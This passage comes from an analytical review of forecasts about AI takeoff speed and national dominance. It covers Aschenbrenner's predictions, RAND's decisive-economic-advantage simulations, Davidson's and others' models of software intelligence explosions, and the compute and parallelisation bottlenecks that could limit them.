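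He does not expect a million times more researchers to make progress a million times faster, because they would have no more experiment compute than the humans had. He considers experiment compute the most important bottleneck. But he thinks they could use it at least ten times better, by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments more wisely.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that most of these researchers had worked on other problems and did not know the laboratories' methods.

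He also allows for a slower start, because the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In this gradual-then-sudden version, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times faster a year later, and at least 10 times faster in 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. He based these dates on what he knew in mid-2024.

Some of his predictions have done well since. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's check of his record, credits him with foreseeing how soon AI would master GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% when he was writing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. This is a reason to take his judgment about AI progress seriously, but it has little bearing on his military forecasts.

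Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, or more. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

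Besides better technology, the coalition had economies many times the size of Iraq's to draw on, and it had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. It stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait and left the Iraqi government in power. Like the invasion of Afghanistan, the war is better evidence that a technological lead wins battles than that it brings control.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of one to three years fits Kokotajlo's arithmetic. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal speed, so 20 to 30 years of progress would take at most two or three years. But he also says that "mere months" could be decisive if the takeoff is rapid. That would require more than a tenfold speed-up, which would produce only about five years of progress in six months.

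The shorter figure rests on the capability gap. A few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above that level, and he suggests that the stronger system could shut down a rival's military by hacking before being widely deployed. He expects even nuclear-armed rivals to be vulnerable.

Aschenbrenner is much more worried about theft than Kokotajlo. He thought the security of American laboratories was so poor that China would steal their main algorithms, which someone could explain in a one-hour call. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo may be right that leaks will not become 100 times more frequent, but a single theft of this kind could wipe out the lead.

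A longer lead would also give a country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure they could control their AI. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead. He thinks a country only two months ahead would almost certainly race on.

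## The view that dominance comes from economic feedback, with or without a sudden phase

A country could also pull decisively ahead if its economy kept growing faster than its rivals'. The usual precedent is the Great Divergence, in which the first countries to industrialise became far richer than the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) begins with the question of whether AI will cause a second one. Such a lead would build up through sales, factories and data centres, so it would not depend on a secret breakthrough or a sudden speed-up in research.

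The most detailed version of this view is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at RAND, an American research organisation. It models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that both have AI able to do any job a person can. A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start, which may fade once its original cause has gone. A decisive economic advantage is a lead, possibly small at first, that feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

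This claim is about income, unlike Bostrom's concept of decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could turn its wealth into military or political control.

### What the model tracks

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap (Δx) is how much better the leader's technology is, and the deployment gap (Δz) is how much more its economy gains from using AI. The hardware gap (Δh) covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and the capital gap (Δκ) covers other machines and buildings. Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

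Together these determine the income gap, Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz). If better technology and wider use of AI make the leader's labour twice as productive, its income is at first about 1.6 times the follower's. It rises to twice the follower's as the leader builds up more capital.

Once the head start is over, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps change as follows:

- Yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz
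- Yearly change in Δz = λzΔz + ρΔx
- Yearly change in Δh = λhΔh + μΔy

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the follower catches up by copying, investing or building. A value of −0.14, for example, would halve the gap in about five years. In the simulations, λz and λh are always negative, but λx can be positive. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI even faster.

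The other three numbers are never negative. β is how much the leader learns from having more AI in use, ρ is how much better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. If the leader's deployment outgrows its hardware, the shortage limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

### When the gaps widen

For the values used in the simulations, a positive λx always widens the gaps. If λx is negative, the gaps can still widen through one of two loops.

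When hardware is plentiful, the leader can learn from its deployed AI, improve the technology and deploy more. The gaps between leader and follower widen if β × ρ > λx × λz. The left side is the strength of this loop. The right side measures how fast technology spreads to the follower and how fast the leader's market saturates. It is positive because λx and λz are both negative.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each halve in five years on their own, so that λx and λz are both −0.14 and their product is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop's strength is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.15, its strength is 0.0225 and the gaps widen, but only by about 1% a year. A lead can therefore meet the formal test for a decisive advantage while growing only slowly, even over decades.

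When hardware is scarce, the leader has to spend some of its extra income on more hardware before it can deploy more AI. The gaps then widen if β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). The sum λh + μ is the rate at which the hardware lead fades after reinvestment, and it is negative in nearly all cases, so the right side is again positive.

If λx is −0.14, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.42. If μ is only 0.01, β has to exceed 2.7, but the highest value in the simulations is 1. Sytsma treats a μ of 0.01 as roughly equivalent to spending an extra 1% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure.

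American spending is now near that level. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase corresponds to a μ of about 0.012. This μ is too low for the loop to win at the rates just used, but if the technology lead faded by 5% a year and the hardware lead by 10%, a β of 0.37 would be enough.

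Spending is also still rising fast. The market researcher TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to raise their capital spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

### How fast automated research could widen the technology gap

History offers no guide to how large λx could become if AI did the research. Sytsma therefore derived an upper limit from estimates by Forethought researchers:

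1. Better AI software has recently been worth a doubling of computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms.
2. If automated research makes this four times faster for the leader alone, the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 a year.
3. Only half of this software progress improves the broader technology that the model measures.
4. Only a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can.

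Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5. At that rate, the leader's technology becomes about 1.65 times better relative to the follower's each year. Research on the sources of AI progress gives some support for the factor of 0.5, but the 0.25, the share of the speed-up that survives copying, is an assumption. If that share were only a tenth, the result would be 0.21 a year.

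The model also uses the result in a way the calculation does not justify. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the gap widens each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap, so the widening itself accelerates. The difference is enormous for a leader that starts about 10% ahead:

| Leader's technology relative to the follower's | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens by 0.5 every year | 13 times | 160 times |
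| The gap widens by half its own size every year (λx = 0.5) | 3.4 times | nearly 3 million times |

The calculation supports the steady path. The simulations use the explosive one, which is slower at first but becomes absurdly large within a decade.

### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values, each covering 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and counted how often the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. If both started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

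| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap if capital adjusts quickly | If capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gaps closed in about a fifth of all runs, however long the head start lasted, though a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. The remaining runs counted as decisive because their gaps were widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

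These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have a positive λx, which guarantees that the gaps widen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. So dominance occurred in nearly four out of five runs where AI progress was self-reinforcing, but in only about one in 18 of the others.

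In 80 of the other 82 cases, the leader won by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through learning and deployment alone. Sytsma attributes this partly to the narrow conditions this loop requires, but with his ranges, the loop's inequality holds in about six out of seven draws with a negative λx. He also notes that growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware, which is the more important reason.

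In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

### What the follower could do

The same report tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader has become five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

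| Strong version of the policy | Hundredfold gap avoided when AI progress feeds on itself | Avoided when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When denial failed against self-reinforcing progress, it delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average, partly because strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx starts at 0.25, the middle of its positive range, it falls only to 0.19 and the gaps keep widening. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would look better.

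Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. That conclusion best fits the cases with self-reinforcing progress, although even early, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only about a quarter of them. In the other cases, strong denial was almost as effective when the follower waited a while, so acting forcefully could make up for some delay.

To use a policy of denial, a follower must also control something the leader needs. At present the United States both leads in AI and restricts China's access to chips, so the leader is the country best placed to use such a policy.

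### Trade, allies and other things left out

The model has only two blocs and leaves out alliances with outsiders and explicit trade in goods. It assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that its owners can keep it under control. Sytsma shows that the feedback from deployment would be weaker while production still depended on people. If followers caught up faster the further behind they fell, the gap would level off at some large size rather than grow forever. Because nobody has measured β or ρ for AI of this kind, he let them range from 0 to 1. The simulations show which mechanisms could produce dominance, but their percentages are not estimates of how likely it is.

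In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson expects that once AI can supply labour, larger economies will grow faster than smaller ones, because they can invest more output in making more labour. But countries that trade with one another grow like a single economy. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output but didn't trade with other countries, those countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

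A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. If the United States passed half, that would be an economic version of the case Christiano conceded, in which a major power pulls ahead.

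Davidson's main doubt is whether the leading country would stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would compete to advise, say, German factories on how to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to make the effort. One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small country could win with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a strong embargo.

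A single company would find it much harder. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and equipment and nine months before rivals match its AI. If this capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, his estimate for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. So for a company, the economic route probably needs a sudden phase too.

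### Who would control the feedback

Who gains from the feedback also depends on what AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. They expect developers to automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and quick to test. They expect chip production to be automated last, because it involves physical work, from mining to running factories. The later loops would add to the earlier ones.

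| Loops needed for an explosion | Longest delay at present | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would control it | Likely countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip design | Many months to make enough new chips | 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
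| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | All of these, plus owners of mines, power plants and other industry | The same countries, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

The percentages exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise because each row adds another source of progress. Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much each loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Better software might multiply it by about ten trillion before reaching physical limits, better chips by another million, and more chips by another 100,000.

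A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, and could leave power with one country or even one company. If software progress soon ran out, AI far beyond human ability would require better chips or new factories. Suppliers would have more influence, and countries that can build quickly would have a better chance. Davidson and colleagues say that strategists have given this slower path relatively little thought.

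This seems to conflict with the RAND model, in which hardware investment lets one bloc dominate, but that bloc could include many countries and companies. If the United States and its suppliers outgrew China together, their bloc would dominate, but its members would still share power. The American government might need the consent of Taiwan or the Netherlands to use that power.

### When the decisive period would come

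If economic feedback decides the outcome, the important period begins when the gaps start to widen, which could be years before AI does most AI research. The hardware gap is already large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It projects that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. American export controls account for some of the hardware gap, so these figures do not show that reinvestment is driving it.

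A decisive period of this kind could also be hard to notice. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, seemed to match the best American models at far lower cost. Sytsma argues in the shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* that a follower can catch up in AI capability and still fall behind in deployment and hardware. He adds that China, which is good at large-scale deployment and construction, might use those strengths to gain an advantage without having the best models.

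Theft would have a similarly limited effect. Even if developers cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, a thief still needs chips to run them on a large scale. National income would be an even later warning sign than AI capability, since China's economy is still more than half the size of America's despite the sevenfold difference in new computing power.

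Dominance without a sudden phase appeared in only 82 of the 4,000 simulations, so the evidence for it is weak. But the simulations keep λx constant for 20 years. In a gradual-then-sudden takeoff, λx would probably be negative while rivals could copy one another and turn positive once the leader's AI did most of its research. Economic feedback during the gradual years would then matter mainly by determining who owned the most chips when research sped up. A follower could lose much of its chance in the later race while its models still seemed close to the best.

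## How sharp the late acceleration would be

In the RAND simulations, the outcome depended mostly on whether the leader's AI research was self-reinforcing, and Sytsma drew the strength of that feedback at random. Other researchers have tried to estimate its strength from evidence on how software improves when more people work on it. In their models, progress is gradual at first and then accelerates. The acceleration may be anything from a brief surge to ten years of progress in one year.

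### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson built an early model of this kind in 2023, while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute.

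In the model, effective compute grows through better chips, better algorithms and more spending on chips. AI helps improve the chips and algorithms as soon as it can do part of that work, and its growing value attracts more spending. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. In his simulations, AI's help shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

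Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow by at least 5 times a year during this period, and possibly by 100 times. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would then take between two and six years. A takeoff of less than a year would probably require a smaller gap. He saw some reason to think the gap might be smaller, because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Tripling the size of an AI model takes about ten times the training compute, which developers could reach in six months if effective compute grew by 100 times a year.

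The gap could also be very wide. AI never gets tired and can memorise enormous amounts of text, so it might do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson noted that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700 with methods that came nowhere near automating all of it.

Even without any discontinuity, he put about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year and 60% on one of less than five years. In a separate list, he gave 25% for less than a year, and he said his numbers were still changing. He expected superintelligence to follow within another year unless people chose to slow down.

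With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to do every cognitive task in 2040. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. An earlier date could mean a steeper takeoff. When Davidson assumed that such an AI needed 100,000 times less compute than his main estimate, his estimated probability of a takeoff lasting under a year rose to 40%.

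### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Davidson later looked at software progress alone, with the stock of chips fixed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth imagine a field in which all progress comes from writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes more papers because researchers have already found the easiest improvements, but two AIs are now writing papers.

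| Doubling | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time taken | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 AI to 2 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| From 2 AIs to 4 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| From 4 AIs to 8 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress can keep accelerating even as research gets harder. If each doubling of the workforce requires more than twice as many papers as the last, progress slows down, because the workforce is only twice as large. If it requires less than twice as many, progress keeps accelerating. At 1.5 times as many, all further doublings would in theory fit into eight months.

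The same condition follows from a standard equation for technological progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it for AI roughly as follows, where S is the level of software, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and C is experiment compute:

- Yearly change in S = constant × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- Research input R = L^α × C^(1−α)
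- L is proportional to S, because AI does all the research

The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. α measures how much research depends on thinking rather than experiments.

If C is fixed, R grows in proportion to S^α. The yearly change in S is then proportional to S^(1 + λα − β), and dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα − β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λα is greater than β.

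Davidson and Houlden call the ratio λα/β the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the example with papers, r is about 1.7 in the case where progress explodes and 0.6 in the case where it fizzles.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

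These figures cover only efficiency, but better software also makes AI more capable. Accounting for both, Eth and Davidson estimated r at about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where the number of chips stops growing, because part of the past progress they measured may have come from having more chips to experiment with.

Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time:

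| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (efficiency of training image-recognition systems) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware offers a fresh set of easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

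The final estimate of r is only slightly above 1, so a small change to one adjustment could mean that progress slows down instead of accelerating. For example, Davidson and Houlden assumed that doubling training efficiency was worth two doublings of software. Experiments with small models suggest it is worth 1.7, which would lower r to about 1.0, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, which would raise r to about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

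### How much progress would fit into a year

Their simulations start when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but with their middle values, 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, it makes software progress only about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times faster speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5.

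Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

They also estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, by one estimate, and they assume that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, and better training material and learning methods could bring further gains.

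| Amount of AI progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and ChatGPT. The simulations hold the number of chips constant, so adding chips would make progress faster than they show. But Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in a single year, because that would need a completely new approach to AI or an enormous improvement in efficiency.

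The range for the limits is especially uncertain. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

In the middle case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so with no new chips, software would have to improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one. An initial eightfold speed-up is enough if progress doesn't slow down much. The feedback loop adds little, because with r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

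### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project models the feedback through research taste. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so it can make faster progress without more chips. The project divides the process into three stages:

1. Developers build an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI can then do all AI research.
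3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls. The project defines superintelligence as being above the best humans by twice as much as they are above the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks.

Automating coding makes research faster, but AI coders soon have to wait for experimental results. The later stages therefore depend on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of uplift takes less time than the last, even without extra chips or further improvement in coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

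In the AI Futures Project's median case, the late acceleration doesn't happen, because each doubling from taste alone takes about 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, although the two models don't measure quite the same thing. But doublings get faster in 38% of the project's simulations. In 17% of simulations, they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind AI 2027, where each took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last.

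These ratios make a big difference after a few doublings. If the first takes a month, ten doublings take:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times as long | 26 months |
| The same | 10 months |
| 0.7 times as long | 3.2 months |

The full model also includes growth in computing power and further coding improvements, so takeoff can be fast even when taste alone would not accelerate it. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gives a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three years.

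Lifland's own forecasts are 30% and 60%. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because AI researchers might turn to work that needs fewer experiments. The increase is much larger for takeoffs of up to three years, since chip production takes time to respond. Kokotajlo, a co-author, trusts the model less for takeoff speeds than for when the Automated Coder arrives.

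In the simulations, early takeoffs are usually fast, partly because the same settings make AI more helpful both before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right. A late takeoff could be extremely fast, because developers will have built up huge stocks of chips by then.

### Time for retraining

In the original model, developers benefited from better algorithms without the delay of training a new AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) corrected this by simulating the leading developer's training runs. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and reduces the chance of a very fast one. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which pushes toward a faster takeoff. The forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose.

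The late phase could not consist of doublings a few days apart if every improvement had to wait three months for a new training run. But developers can also improve an existing model by giving it better tools or some extra training, which takes much less time according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025).

Developers could also use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could finish a run three times faster and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right as long as efficiency keeps improving, though a delay of several months matters if the whole takeoff would otherwise last less than a year.

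### Running short of experiment compute

How much a shortage of experiment compute would slow AI researchers depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with a number called ρ. If thinking and computing power have equal weight, and each is set to 1 at today's level, then:

Speed of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with C fixed at 1 the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, this limit is 32 times today's speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30. The limit falls to 4 times today's speed for a ρ of −0.5 and to twice today's speed for a ρ of −1.

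Davidson and Houlden's equation treats ρ as zero, so it has no such maximum. A limit of 30 would make little difference to most of their results, since the largest initial speed-up they consider is 32, but a limit of 4 would rule out three years of progress in one year from software alone.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how well thinking can replace computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the most thorough recent study of the feedback loop. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether researchers need bigger experiments as the best models get bigger. If they do, better software may not let them run more of the experiments that matter.

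Eth and Davidson, like Aschenbrenner, expect AI researchers to make better use of the available computing power, for example by stopping each experiment as soon as the result is clear. As algorithms improve, the same experiment also needs less computing power. Small experiments can be informative too. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

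A shortage of training compute may be harder to get around. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that better algorithms have helped much more in very large training runs than in small ones. If that continued, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use. But developers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

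The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, rather than staying fixed. That growth would add much more computing power during a takeoff lasting several years than during one lasting a few months, so a shortage of computing power weakens the case for the fastest takeoffs more than the case for a substantial speed-up.

### Work that more copies cannot speed up

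Adding researchers doesn't help if they have to wait for one another or all make the same discovery. The economist Phil Trammell points out that a second factory can double the output of goods, but a second research team doesn't double progress if it writes the same paper as the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that earlier models leave out how far people can divide research, coordinate it and combine the results.

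Davidson and Houlden's λ accounts for duplicated work. With λ at 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a million has the same effect on progress as multiplying it by 4,000 with no duplication. But in their equation, another copy of an AI researcher always helps a little. If developers can divide research into only a limited number of useful parts, extra copies will eventually add nothing.

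AI that thinks faster could shorten a chain of steps even when extra copies could not, but the time an experiment has to run would stay the same unless the experiment itself became more efficient. One of the forecasters behind the August update allows for unknown delays of this kind by giving a 25% chance that getting from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything can't take less than six months.

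### Feedback while people still do part of the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. Before then, a doubling of software adds less than a doubling of research effort, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or computing power. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

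- how strongly research effort improves algorithms,
- how strongly more capable AI adds to research effort, and
- how strongly better algorithms make AI more capable.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They estimate that the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency to research effort is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Making training about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points, so each extra point requires algorithms to be about 15% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

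Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how much each point actually adds to productivity. As a rough check, they used a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The AI had gained 16 points since a time when it offered little clear benefit, which works out to about 9% a point. Meeting the condition would have required about a tenfold productivity gain over those 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

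This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%, if research effort had still only tripled. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore can't show whether feedback is already strong enough.

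Feedback could also be strong for a while and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and expect AI to cause them because it helps much more with some parts of research than with others.

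In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, whereas human researchers kept making progress as they spent more. This is evidence of a burst of progress that levels off in one narrow task. It is weaker evidence about future AI with better research taste, which might find different kinds of improvements.

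Acceleration may also be limited to work that AI can easily check, such as code and mathematics. AI might then get much better at making algorithms efficient but improve more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method that improved AI in general.

Outside forecasters have been cautious about predicting a large acceleration. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is not directly comparable, because it assumes that AI has already taken over AI research.

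In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the general condition, say the least certain link in the loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The parameter that matters most

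How sharp the late phase would be depends most on r, the returns to research with a fixed supply of chips. The table uses Davidson and Houlden's equation with the lowest, middle and highest values in their range for r. Each case keeps r constant and uses their middle values for everything else.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Speed of progress after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
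| 0.4 | 37% longer | 1/23 of the initial speed |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 1.4 times the initial speed |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 4.5 times the initial speed |

The speed after ten doublings differs by a factor of about 100 between the two ends of the range, while estimates of the initial speed-up, from 2 to 32, span only a factor of 16. The initial speed-up still largely determines how much happens in the first few months, especially if r is close to 1, as its middle estimate suggests.

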